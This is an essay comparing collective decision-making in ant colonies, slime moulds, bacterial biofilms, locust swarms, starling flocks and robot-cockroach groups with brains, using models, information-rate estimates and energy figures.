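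Members of a group may also have conflicting interests, though this matters least in colonies. The Times of Israel's *In real-life version of the 'piano movers puzzle,' ants won* quotes Feinerman as saying that "an ant colony is actually a family", and Marshall told Inside Science that the interests of bees and ants coincide with those of their group. Raider ants are an extreme case, because members of a clone are about as closely related as the cells of one body. Locusts, by contrast, sometimes eat one another, and contact from behind can keep a locust moving because it risks being eaten. A model that gives every member the same goal may suit a colony but leave out one reason a locust swarm marches.

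Finally, biologists can study an ant colony at two levels, and a finding at one may be false at the other. Decoys mislead individual ants but not colonies, so it is wrong to say simply that "ants" choose rationally or irrationally. It can also be hard to tell which level produces an ability. In an interview with CORDIS, Feinerman describes ants carrying a load through a field of rocks. Their collective motion helps to roll the load over the rocks, but they would get stuck in dead ends if individual ants did not use their own knowledge of the way home to lead the group out. To find out how much of a colony's intelligence comes from interactions, researchers need to know what each ant can do alone. Colonies are easier to study than brains in this respect, because researchers can give a single ant the colony's task but cannot give a neuron the brain's.

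## Experiments on slime moulds and bacteria

Slime moulds and bacteria have no neurons, yet biologists describe both in terms taken from brains and computers. Experiments on them can show what a system can do without neurons, which experiments on ant colonies cannot, because every ant has a brain.

### How a slime mould finds the shorter way

The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell in the form of a network of tubes. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* explains that the tube walls are a gel and that a more liquid part of the cell flows inside them. The walls contract about once every two minutes, which pushes the liquid back and forth and moves nutrients and chemical signals around the cell. The organism can rearrange its tubes within a few hours when conditions change.

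Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), in *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, let the slime mould fill a labyrinth and put food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a tube connected the two points along the shortest path. The cell already occupied every corridor, so it only had to leave the wrong ones, whereas a rat in a maze has to search for the exit. NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000) reported that slime mould experts thought the result "far from remarkable". The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* adds that researchers have never given a slime mould the same maze twice, so these experiments test navigation, not learning.

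Ants can solve the same kind of problem. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* describes a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Argentine ants formed a trail along the shortest path through it, and when experimenters blocked that path, the ants found the next shortest. A slime mould that began by filling the maze had tubes only on the shortest path after 12 hours. Ants reinforce busy trails with pheromone, and the slime mould thickens busy tubes.

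Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, put this reinforcement into equations. The flow Q through a tube is

Q = D(p₁ − p₂)/L

where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its two ends, L is its length and D is its conductivity, which measures how easily liquid passes through. D rises with the fourth power of the radius, so a tube twice as wide has 16 times the conductivity. The tube then adapts to the flow:

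dD/dt = f(Q) − D

The first term makes busy tubes thicken, and the second makes every tube shrink, so an unused tube disappears.

Suppose two tubes connect the same two pieces of food, one of length 1 and one of length 2. Both start with conductivity 0.5, and together they carry a flow of 1. The pressure difference is the same for both, so the short tube carries twice as much as the long one. With the simplest rule, f(Q) = Q, and time steps of one unit, each tube's new conductivity equals the flow it has just carried.

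| Step | Conductivity of short and long tube | Flow in short and long tube |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.89 and 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.89 and 0.11 | 0.94 and 0.06 |

The ratio between the flows doubles at each step, from 2:1 to 16:1, until the long tube has practically gone.

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé and colleagues describe the process as lowering a cost function which, leaving out a constant factor, is the sum of LQ²/D over the tubes. At the start of the example, the total would be 1.5 if the flow split evenly and 2 if it all went through the short tube. The actual split gives 1.33, the lowest possible for those tubes. Electric current divides among resistors in the same way, but the slime mould's tubes, unlike ordinary resistors, change in response to the flow, and the total falls to 1 when only the short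 tube is left.

The shorter tube does not survive under every version of the rule. For their main simulation, Tero and colleagues used f(Q) = Q¹·⁸/(1 + Q¹·⁸). A tube with a conductivity of 0.01 and a flow of 0.02 grows under the simple rule, because 0.02 is more than 0.01, but shrinks under this steeper one, because f(Q) is only about 0.0009. A short tube that starts out very thin can therefore disappear while a long one that is already thick survives.

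### Rebuilding the Tokyo railway

Tero and colleagues also tested the slime mould on a map of the Tokyo region, with 36 pieces of food at the positions of cities. The cell started at Tokyo, spread over most of the land and then thinned out into a network of tubes. In some trials, they lit the mountains and lakes, because the slime mould avoids bright light. They compared the tube networks with the real railway, measuring length and distance relative to the shortest network that could join all the cities.

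| Measure | Railway | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | About 1.8 | 1.75 on average |
| Average distance between cities | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Single faults that would cut off part of the network | 4% | 14% with the light, 20% without |

The slime mould's network was similar to the railway in total length and average distance between points, but a random fault was several times more likely to split it. The railway has not been proven optimal, so the resemblance does not show that the slime mould found the best solution.

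With suitable settings, the model produced networks with a higher ratio of fault tolerance to length than the railway or the slime mould (0.7, compared with about 0.5 for both), while the distances between cities were almost the same. Tero and colleagues suggest using the model for networks of remote sensors that have to organise themselves. Such a design would draw on the slime mould's behaviour without relying on the idea that the slime mould resembles a brain.

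Dębińska (2026), in *Model organism as boundary object*, argues that comparisons between slime mould and human networks rest on analogy, metaphor and equivocation. Researchers must turn the slime mould's living tubes into points and lines before comparing them with anything. In the Tokyo experiment, this step leaves out what the two networks are for. A railway carries passengers between permanent cities, while a slime mould eats its food and moves on.

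### Choosing between two arms

In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave slime moulds the two-armed bandit, a problem psychologists use with people. In it, a gambler with two slot machines has to decide how long to try both before playing only the one that seems to pay better.

For the slime mould, each machine was an arm made of 31 one-millimetre blocks of agar jelly, some of which contained oats. The researchers put a small piece of slime mould between two arms and photographed it every ten minutes for up to 48 hours. They counted an arm as chosen if the cell reached its end first. When one arm had four evenly spaced food blocks and the other had eight, the cell explored about seven blocks on each arm before continuing along the better one. When the food blocks were placed at random, it explored about 11 blocks on each arm. Cells also chose the better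 arm more often than chance when the arms had 11 and 16 food blocks, and when both had eight but one contained twice as much oat in total.

Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible decision rules by how well each predicted the cells' moves. The best was

P(right) = R/(R + L)

where R and L are the numbers of food blocks found so far on the right and left arms, plus one each. After five finds on the right and two on the left, R is 6 and L is 3, so the cell moves right with a probability of two thirds. A rule based only on whether the next block contained food predicted the moves poorly, which suggests that past finds influenced the cell.

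This rule ignores empty blocks. Suppose the cell has found food in three of four blocks on the left and in four of 12 on the right. The left arm looks much richer, but the rule predicts that the cell will choose the right arm with a probability of five ninths. Testing cells on such arms could show whether they follow the rule or whether it was only the best of the ten. If they do follow it, no part of the cell needs information about the totals, because each part could respond to the food it has found.

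Slime moulds also make mistakes that ant colonies avoid. Reid and colleagues cite work by Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman, who found that *Physarum* makes some of the same economically irrational choices as people and honeybees. Ant colonies may resist decoys because no ant has to compare the nests, whereas the slime mould does compare food sources. Its errors fit this explanation and show that a system without a brain can still choose irrationally.

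### Memory in the width of tubes

Kramar and Alim (2021), in *Encoding memory in tube diameter hierarchy of living flow network*, studied how a slime mould might remember where it has found food. They put a small amount of food, usually dead bacteria, beside its network of tubes and filmed the network. Within about 15 minutes, tubes near the food had grown up to twice as wide, while many farther away had shrunk. The new pattern lasted until the end of the 45-minute analysis. In a longer recording, a ring of thick tubes still marked the place after five hours, when the food was almost gone.

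The widening travelled at about 15 micrometres per second, the same speed as particles carried by the flow. Kramar and Alim propose that food makes the cell release a substance that softens the tube walls, and that the flow carries it through the network. Their model predicted that cells with slower contractions would take longer to respond, and this was true of the networks they measured. They have not identified the substance, but suspect ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. From their measurements, they ruled out the liquid rubbing against the walls as the cause. Tubes with more flow may therefore thicken, at least at first, because of what the liquid carries. Tero and colleagues' equations do not specify this mechanism.

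A lasting trace is a useful memory only if it affects what the organism does later. Kramar and Alim could not test this directly, because no two slime moulds have networks that differ only by a past meal. Instead, they compared tubes that were already thick when new food arrived. Those near the food hardly shrank and soon recovered, while a distant one lost about half its diameter. The existing widths of the tubes therefore affect how the network responds to food, but the comparison does not show that an earlier meal changed a later choice.

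If the tube widths do work as a memory, they are more like a brain's connections than a bee swarm's head counts, because each of perhaps thousands of tubes has its own width. But the tubes also transport food, so a new meal can overwrite the traces of old ones. Like ants, which follow scent marks, *Physarum* also stores information outside its body. It uses its slime trail to avoid places it has already searched.

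### Whether a slime mould computes

Solé and colleagues say that the slime mould does not compute the best path internally "in any representational sense". In their view, the path emerges from how the tubes grow within the maze, so the maze is partly responsible for it. *On Having No Head* describes the same organism as computing optimal paths. Whiting, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Physarum learning chip*, go further and treat the layout of food as data and the finished network as the result. The biologist Michael Levin co-wrote all three papers, so the disagreement may partly be about what "compute" means.

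The maze contributes less to the solution than Solé and colleagues' account may suggest. Rats also need walls to have a maze to solve, and Solé and colleagues say that the walls contain no information about which route is best. The walls do save the slime mould some work, because its body fills every corridor and each route becomes a tube that resists flow in proportion to its length. The organism therefore does not have to list or measure the routes. The flows still carry information about the lengths, and the tubes change in response, which is enough for information processing in the broad sense.

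Calling this process a computation adds little to the flow model. It can even mislead, because someone who believes that the organism computes shortest paths would not expect a thick, long tube to prevail over a thin, short one. The computational description is more useful for the two-armed bandit. Biologists do not yet know exactly how the cell combines what it finds, but the decision rule already predicts which arms should mislead it. This use is like Marr's middle level, where researchers can describe a procedure before they understand the material that carries it out.

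Neither case requires a program. Whiting and colleagues tried to influence the slime mould more directly by growing it across a grid of electrodes. Applying a low-frequency voltage to some of the electrodes strengthened the connections between them and weakened connections elsewhere. This is closer to training a neural network than to giving a computer instructions, so the slime mould probably still isn't a computer by Brette's definition.

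### Electrical waves in bacterial films

Bacteria often live in biofilms, dense communities that can contain billions of cells. In *Ion channels enable electrical communication within bacterial communities*, Prindle, Liu and colleagues (2015) studied biofilms of *Bacillus subtilis*, which grow in bursts. The outer cells take up most of the nutrient glutamate, leaving the inner cells short of it. Growth at the edge periodically stops, which lets more glutamate reach the inner cells.

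Cells keep a voltage across their outer membranes, and the researchers followed it with a fluorescent dye. The voltage rose and fell in step across the whole biofilm, a pattern they analysed in more than 75 biofilms and traced to potassium. A cell short of glutamate opens a channel called YugO and releases potassium, which alters the voltage of its neighbours. The change makes it harder for them to take up glutamate, so they release potassium too. The signal crossed the biofilm at a steady speed without weakening, whereas potassium that only diffused would have slowed and faded.

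Several tests support this account. When the researchers raised the potassium outside the cells to match the level inside, the oscillations stopped. Bacteria without the YugO gene released no potassium when glutamate ran short. The researchers also built a model with one potassium channel and a leak of current, much simpler than the related Hodgkin–Huxley equations for neurons. It predicted that a less efficient channel would make the signal fade with distance. When they removed the part of YugO that controls its opening, the signal weakened from the centre to the edge, as predicted.

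The comparison with neurons was a useful guide for this research. Rorot (2026) argues in *Looking for keys in model organisms* that Prindle and colleagues started from neurons, where ion channels carry signals, and reasoned that similar channels might do so in a biofilm. Rorot warns that this approach can become circular if scientists borrow a property from neurons and then treat its presence in bacteria as evidence about neurons. Prindle and colleagues largely avoided this by testing the channel's role directly. They also had a reason unrelated to neurons for investigating electrical signalling, because glutamate carries an electric charge and its uptake depends on the membrane's voltage.

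Anyone who expected biofilms to signal as neurons do would have been surprised by some details. Nerve impulses usually begin when sodium enters the cell, but sodium levels in the biofilm did not oscillate. Bacteria send their signal when glutamate runs short, whereas many neurons are excited when glutamate arrives. According to Physics Today's *ion channels facilitate long distance communication among bacteria*, the potassium wave resembles a slow wave of depressed membrane voltage in the brain that researchers have linked to migraine. This comparison is much weaker than one with the impulses neurons use to process information.

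The signal is also hard to separate from the material that carries it. The potassium wave signals a shortage, but it also directly reduces the outer cells' ability to feed, which leaves more for the cells inside. Robots could copy the pattern by radio, but their messages would not have this effect unless engineers added it separately.

Later work suggests that the signalling is more widespread and more complicated than it first appeared. *Emergence of ion-channel-mediated electrical oscillations in Escherichia coli biofilms* reports it in a distantly related species, and the review *Physical communication pathways in bacteria* describes potassium waves that reach other species outside the biofilm. In *Electrically induced bacterial membrane-potential dynamics correspond to cellular proliferation capacity*, growing cells and cells that had stopped growing responded in opposite directions to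 the same electrical pulse. The paper adds that only some of the cells in a biofilm pass signals on, and that nobody knows how cells decode them.

Electrical activity alone is not evidence of signalling. *Spontaneous electrical low-frequency oscillations* reports that two species of amoeba produce neuron-like spikes that change in response to chemicals but have no visible effect on the amoebae's behaviour. Single *E. coli* cells also produce spikes with no clear link to behaviour. The evidence for signalling in *Bacillus* is stronger because researchers know what starts the electrical wave, which channel carries it and how it affects feeding.

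Biofilms can also retain a pattern. The review *Illuminating the dark majority* describes experiments in which blue light changed the membrane voltage of *Bacillus* cells within seconds by driving potassium out through the YugO ion channel. The change lasted for hours after a brief exposure, so researchers could write a pattern into a biofilm, cell by cell. The review suggests that bacterial communities may be capable of "distributed computations". To do this, the cells would need to combine the information they store and act on the result.

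### Levin's case for cognition at many scales

Levin thinks such findings are part of a wider pattern in which the parts of living things pursue goals and process information at every scale. He calls this "cognition all the way down", and it does not require a cell to think as a person does. As with the word "machine", he wants researchers to use experiments to decide whether a concept from psychology, such as memory, is useful for a system without a brain.

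His group's best-known evidence comes from planarian flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Rorot describes an experiment in which the researchers cut worms and briefly treated them with octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. Many worms grew a second head, and a few a third. In later experiments, altered worms regrew the same abnormal body when cut again, without further treatment. Levin's group concludes that a lasting electrical pattern stores part of the body plan.

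The word "memory" is useful here because it led the group to look for something that experimenters could rewrite. It is less clear that the cells are cognitive. Rorot points out that Levin's approach partly stipulates what counts as an "agent", then uses these agents to compare cells with whole organisms. An electrical pattern can guide growth even if no one calls the cells agents, so the worry about overly broad definitions applies here too.

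The danger is easier to see in a related field, plant neurobiology. Its supporters, including František Baluška, who wrote *On Having No Head* with Levin, have described the ends of some root cells as "plant synapses". They argue that the cells release the growth hormone auxin in small packets, as neurons release their chemical messengers. Alpi and colleagues replied that the evidence for the packets was weak, and that plants move auxin from cell to cell over long distances, which neurons do not do with their messengers. They also said that similar molecules do not imply similar organs. Rorot thinks the flatworm and biofilm research has better support because experimenters changed the signals and observed the effects.

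Rorot also criticises this research as too conservative because it looks mainly for counterparts to the firing of neurons and tends to treat signalling as separate from metabolism, although the two are closely connected in a biofilm and probably in a brain. The flatworms have a nervous system, and signals along its nerve cords can stop an extra head from growing, so they are not a pure case of cognition without neurons.

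## Measurements of speed, size and energy

Gershenson's practical argument against using the brain as a model for swarms rests on figures for speed and size. In *Intelligence as Information Processing*, he writes that neurons interact within milliseconds and insects within seconds. He says mammal brains have up to about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, while the largest recorded insect swarms, of locusts, have about 10¹¹ members in 200 square kilometres. Most of these figures are about right, but they support his conclusion less directly than they seem to.

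### Counting neurons and locusts

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) describes the usual method of estimating how many neurons a brain has, in which researchers break up the tissue in detergent, stain the cell nuclei, count those in tiny samples of the liquid and scale up. The familiar figure of 86 billion for humans comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five elderly women's brains and found an average of 67 billion, with the true mean estimated to lie between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the familiar figure and stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death.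 The dispute hardly affects Gershenson's argument, since even 61 billion is within a factor of two of 10¹¹.

The number of synapses is less certain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) estimates it by multiplying the average number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, then halving the result because every synapse joins two neurons. An error in either average carries over into the total. The usual round figure is still 10¹⁴.

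Gershenson's figure for the number of locusts in a swarm covering 200 square kilometres is about ten times too high. *Desert Locust Q&A*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives 40 to 80 million adults per square kilometre, or 8 to 16 billion over that area. *Locusts can cause mass destruction*, a newspaper article, describes a swarm that reached Kenya in 1954 with 10 billion locusts over 77 square miles (about 200 square kilometres), which is within the FAO range.

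Swarms of 10¹¹ insects do exist, but they cover far more ground. The FAO reported one in Kenya in January 2020 that measured 40 by 60 kilometres and, according to *Locusts the latest curse of East Africa* (Blandy, 2020), could have contained up to 200 billion insects. Guinness World Records' *Greatest concentration of insects* lists a much larger swarm, of 12.5 trillion Rocky Mountain locusts, which crossed Nebraska in the 1870s and covered an area slightly larger than Spain. That estimate is very rough, because an observer worked out the area from the swarm's speed and the time it took to pass. Another estimate is 3.5 trillion. Even the lower figure is many times the number of neurons in a human brain.

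### How many messages pass each second

A neuron takes roughly a millisecond to affect another, but it usually waits much longer between signals. Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a neuron in the mammalian cortex typically fires only a few times a second. A locust may well adjust to its neighbours about as often, so the gap between milliseconds and seconds doesn't mean that neurons interact about a thousand times as often as insects. The neuron's advantage is that each time it fires, the signal reaches a thousand or so synapses.

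Whole systems can be compared by the number of messages their units receive each second, counting each signal from another unit as one message. If each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses passes on one signal a second, the brain's total is 10¹⁴ messages a second. A swarm of 10¹¹ locusts would total 10¹² messages a second if each locust took in the movements of ten neighbours once a second. A colony of 10,000 ants would total 1,000 if each ant touched another every ten seconds. The insect rates are only round guesses, but the brain would still have the highest total if they were ten times higher.

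This count treats each insect as a single unit, although each has its own brain. If an insect has 250,000 neurons with 100 synapses each, and each synapse again passes on one message a second, then 25 million messages a second pass inside every insect, and the ranking changes.

| System | Messages per second between units | Messages per second with insects' own neurons included |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
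| Swarm of 10¹¹ locusts | 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Colony of 10,000 ants | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |

The brain handles a hundred times as many messages as the locust swarm by the first count, but the swarm handles 25,000 times as many as the brain by the second. Neither unit is the natural one. The branches of a neuron combine signals before it fires, so a neuroscientist could divide the brain into smaller units and raise its total too.

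Nearly all the messages in the second count stay inside the heads of individual locusts, where 10¹¹ small brains do much the same work of flying and feeding. The count is therefore no reason to conclude that a locust swarm can out-think a person. In the ant colony, 250 million messages pass between neurons for every one that passes between ants. What the ants can work out together depends mostly on how much information passes between them.

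Communication between people is also much slower than communication within a brain. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. If each carries 10 bits a second, the halves can exchange two billion bits a second. Two people in conversation have twice as many neurons as one, but comfortable speech carries only about 13 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. This difference partly explains why two people don't form a single mind the way the two halves of a brain do.

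### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate how much information people process when they act, remember or perceive. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded have to memorise it first. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits a second. Estimates for other tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a fixed limit.

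The six million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, some hundred million times what the person uses. Even a single cortical neuron sends a few signals a second at about 2 bits each, or roughly 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's behaviour.

These figures measure the brain's output, not how much processing happens inside it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the estimate covers only distinctions that affect the result of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. A low output rate is therefore not evidence that a person or a colony processes little information.

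Insects show a similar gap. Zheng and Meister analysed an experiment in which a tethered fly tried to turn with its moving surroundings. The fly's response carried 0.62 bits a second, while one neuron in its visual system carries about a hundred times as much information about the same kind of movement. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the experiment measured only one aspect of flight and that a free insect may do better.

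Contacts between ants can carry even less information. In the recruitment experiments on desert ants, an ant mistook each of three messages for each of the other two about 30% of the time. It therefore read a message correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. By Shannon's formula, such a contact carries at most 0.014 bits, which is log₂3 (1.585 bits) minus the 1.571 bits of uncertainty that remain. If all the ants in the colony of 10,000 communicated this badly, their 1,000 messages a second would carry at most about 14 bits, little more than one neuron does.

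Real colonies have channels that carry more information. The scent marks that longhorn crazy ants lay around a load carried about 1.39 bits each, not far below the 2 bits of a neuron's signal. An ant that leads a nestmate to a new nest can pass on much more, though slowly. Biologists comparing a colony with a brain should therefore measure the information in each kind of signal, because an estimate based only on counting contacts could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

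Zheng and Meister also ask why people can think about only one thing at a time when their senses handle so much at once. One explanation they discuss is that nervous systems evolved to steer a single body, which can be in only one place and take one path. If this is right, colonies should be largely free of the limit, because they have many bodies in many places. When people face two tasks at once, they have to delay the second. An experimenter could give a colony a nest to choose and a food source to exploit at once, and see whether either decision slows the other. Some delay would be likely if both tasks needed the same ants, but it should shrink in larger colonies. The comparison with a brain would instead suggest that a bottleneck remains however many ants are added.

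### Half a second and two days

A monkey can make a simple visual choice in about half a second, while a bee swarm may take hours or days to choose a home. A swarm that spends 16 hours searching, spread over two days, takes about 115,000 times as long as the monkey.

Converting both times into rounds of interaction removes much of this difference. If a neuron needs ten milliseconds to change how another neuron fires, the monkey's brain has 50 rounds in half a second. For the bees, a round begins when a scout dances for a site and ends when another bee, having followed the dance and inspected the site, returns and starts to dance herself. If this takes half an hour, the swarm has 32 rounds in 16 hours, and a swarm that decides in four hours has only eight. If each of the 32 rounds took ten milliseconds, the swarm would decide in about a third of a second.

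The result again depends on the unit. If every brief contact between bees counts as a round and takes ten seconds, the swarm has 5,760 rounds. If a round for neurons takes one millisecond, as Gershenson's figure suggests, the monkey has 500. The swarm then needs about 12 times as many rounds, but each lasts 10,000 times as long, so clock speed still accounts for most of the difference. The half-hour round seems better for this comparison because a recruited scout normally inspects a site before she advertises it, so the swarm gains independent evidence only as fast as bees can fly there and back.

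In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used a similar calculation to argue that the brain cannot work like an ordinary serial program. People recognise things in well under a second, which leaves time for fewer than a hundred steps from one neuron to the next, so many neurons must work at once. Similarly, in a swarm of bees that decides in four hours, or eight rounds, no scout has time to compare 20 sites by visiting each in turn. Even in 16 hours, 20 visits would leave only 12 of the 32 rounds for recruiting other bees. Swarms therefore need to evaluate sites in parallel, at least when time is short. This is a real similarity between swarms and brains, and it depends on how many steps each has time for, regardless of how long a step takes.

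The rate of output, by contrast, differs greatly between brains and swarms. A brain that chooses between left and right in half a second produces 2 bits a second. A swarm that takes 16 hours to choose among 16 equally likely sites produces 4 bits in total, or about 0.00007 bits a second. That rate would be far too slow for catching prey, but it is enough for a swarm because it needs to choose a home only once.

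### How fast a flock turns

Members of a group can affect one another quickly. For *Information transfer and behavioural inertia in starling flocks* (2014), Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues filmed starlings over Rome with three cameras and reconstructed each bird's path in three dimensions. They compared the paths of every pair of birds to find which turned first and by how much. The first few birds to turn were close together, so the turn must have spread from bird to bird. If all the birds had reacted separately to the same threat, the earliest ones would have been scattered through the flock.

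The turn moved through the flock at 20 to 40 metres a second, while the birds flew at 7 to 12. It reached 400 birds in little more than half a second and hardly weakened. *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings* (2013), an earlier version of the study, gave 10 to 20 metres a second. A compact flock of 400 is about seven birds across, since 7.4³ is roughly 400, so the turn took around 70 milliseconds to pass from one bird to the next. That is much closer to the timescale of neurons than to the seconds Gershenson gives.

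The steady speed was a surprise, because standard models predicted something slower. If each bird simply copies the average direction of its neighbours, a turn spreads like a drop of ink in still water. It fades as it goes, and needs four times as long to travel twice as far. In the starling flocks, twice the distance took only twice the time. Attanasi and colleagues explain this by adding inertia. A bird cannot change how sharply it is turning in an instant, so once it begins to turn it continues, and the turn travels on as a wave. Their equation also predicts that the speed, measured in birds per second, is proportional to

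1/√(1 − Φ)

where Φ is the alignment of the flock, from 0 for random directions to 1 for perfect agreement. Raising Φ from 0.96 to 0.99 changes this expression from 5 to 10 and so doubles the speed. The recorded flocks followed the predicted pattern, and in the 2013 version the relationship explained 74% of the variation in speed between 12 flocks.

The match does not prove the theory right, because other models also produce turns that spread at a constant speed. The measured speed is therefore better established than any one explanation for it. *Collective Turns in Spinless Flocks* (2025) describes a model without the "spin" variable that carries the turn in Attanasi and colleagues' equations. Turns still spread at a constant speed through simulated flocks of 500, and again spread faster when the flock was better aligned. In *Self-reorganization and Information Transfer in Massive Schools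 of Fish* (2025), turns spread at a steady speed through 1,000 simulated fish that responded to what they saw.

A fast signal can still take a long time to cross a large group. A flock with a thousand times as many birds at the same spacing is ten times as wide, so at a steady signal speed it takes ten times as long to turn. *A mechanistic understanding of collective escape in starling flocks* (2026) reports that turns also take longer to cross a flock shaped like a column. Even at 30 metres a second, a signal would need more than half an hour to travel the length of the 60-kilometre locust swarm in Kenya. This makes Gershenson's remark that insects interact only with their neighbours more important than his remark about speed. A brain is small and has long fibres that link distant regions directly, while a signal in a locust swarm has to pass through all the insects in between.

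### What a message costs

*Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013) gives the power consumption of the human cortex as about 20 watts. Divided among 10¹⁴ messages a second, that would be about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per message. Most of this energy, though not all, is used for messages. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* (2014), signalling uses about four times as much energy as the brain's other processes, and synapses probably account for the largest part.

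Computers also spend most of their energy on moving information. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) reports that a chip may use about 20 femtojoules to add two numbers but 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. At those rates, a machine that did 10¹⁵ additions a second would use 20 watts for the arithmetic, the same as the cortex. Fetching both numbers from memory for every addition would take another 1.3 million watts. Engineers avoid most of that energy use by keeping data close to the circuits that process it.

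Energy use also depends heavily on the task. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018) tested a computer designed to imitate networks of neurons. The computer used 5.9 microjoules for each simulated signal at a synapse, almost the same as an ordinary computer cluster. In earlier tests on simpler networks, the same kind of machine used about 20 nanojoules, some 300 times less. Both figures are far above the brain's 0.2 picojoules, but they measure the energy used to simulate a synapse, and a program can do a task such as recognising a face without simulating the visual cortex.

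Comparing colonies with brains in this way is even less fair. The FAO says that a desert locust eats about two grams of vegetation a day. If each gram provides 3,000 joules, a locust runs on about 0.07 watts and a swarm of 10¹¹ locusts on about seven billion watts, as much as several large power stations produce. If each of 10,000 ants uses 50 microwatts, the colony needs only half a watt, much less than a human brain. But if the ants make 1,000 contacts a second, that is half a millijoule per message, over two billion times the brain's figure. Ants would use most of this energy anyway, because they have to walk, dig and carry. Touching a nestmate on the way probably takes very little extra energy, and that extra energy is what matters for whether a colony can sustain more communication.

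### What follows from slow parts and large numbers

Slow parts leave a system with fewer steps before a deadline. In the half second before a falcon arrives, starlings can pass a signal along about seven birds, while ants that meet every ten seconds cannot pass one on. Over an eight-hour day, however, each of those ants has 2,880 meetings. A procedure that takes 1,000 rounds would finish in ten seconds in a brain with ten-millisecond rounds and in under three hours in the colony, and it would give the same answer in both. In the theorems about groups of simple agents, what a group can compute likewise depends on its members' memories, names and connections, not on how long a round lasts.

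A slow system reaches the same answer as a fast one only if the information survives until the group needs it. A scent that fades in 20 minutes is useless if the colony needs it three hours later, and a swarm living on stored honey has limited time to search. Thagard's point about energy applies in such cases, because a slow system may run out of food before it has an answer. To judge whether a colony is too slow for its task, a biologist should compare the speed of its interactions with how quickly its surroundings change and its marks fade. Every colony is slow compared with a neuron, so that comparison alone cannot settle the question.

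Adding members to a group gives it more senses and more memory, but does not guarantee that it can use the extra information. Zheng and Meister calculate that a brain's synapses could store up to about 50 terabytes, while a person who took in information as fast as a champion card memoriser, day and night for a century, would acquire less than four gigabytes. Storage is therefore unlikely to limit a brain, and the same may be true of a colony with thousands of small brains.

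How much processing extra members add depends on how they communicate. Suppose each of 10,000 ants has counted the seeds in one patch and the colony needs the total. If they all report to one ant, one per round, it takes about 10,000 rounds. If they meet in pairs, add their counts and send one ant from each pair to the next round, it takes 14 rounds. Doubling the colony adds 10,000 rounds with the first method and only one with the second. But the faster method requires every ant to meet the right partner at the right time, which ants that meet at random cannot arrange. When contacts are also noisy, extra members can slow a group down, since the bound on the time needed to spread a rumour grows with the number of uninformed ants. Engineers who add more AI agents to a team also have to deal with communication overhead.

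## Tests with robot swarms and groups of AI agents

Engineers can test whether a description of how a group decides leaves out anything important by building a group from it and seeing whether that group behaves like the original. Biologists can go further by putting robots that follow the description into a living group, where a poor substitute should disrupt what the animals do.

### Robots among cockroaches

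Cockroaches like to rest together in the dark. In *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices*, Halloy and colleagues (2007) put 16 cockroaches in a circular arena a metre across, with two identical shelters that could each hold the whole group. In other trials, four small robots replaced four of the cockroaches.

The robots ran a model that the researchers had already fitted to cockroaches. An insect wanders at random, is less likely to enter a shelter the fuller it is, and leaves at the rate

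Q = θ/(1 + ρ(x/S)ⁿ)

where x is the number of insects under the shelter and S is the number it can hold. The highest possible leaving rate, θ, is lower in a darker shelter, while ρ and n determine how much company matters. If ρ is 1,000, n is 2 and the shelter holds 40, an insect with nine companions stays about 39 times as long as one resting alone. A small lead for one shelter therefore grows until most of the group is there, although no cockroach compares the two.

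Mixed groups made a clear choice in 28 of 30 trials, with 75% of the cockroaches and 85% of the robots under the same shelter. Their choices followed the same pattern as those of 16 insects. The robots could simply have been following the cockroaches, so the researchers also tried shelters of different darkness. Groups of insects settled on one shelter in 22 of 30 trials and chose the darker one in 73% of those. The researchers then added robots that preferred the lighter shelter. Mixed groups chose the lighter one 61% of the time, compared with 27% for insects alone. In the other 39% of cases, the insects drew the robots under the darker shelter, so the insects and robots influenced each other.

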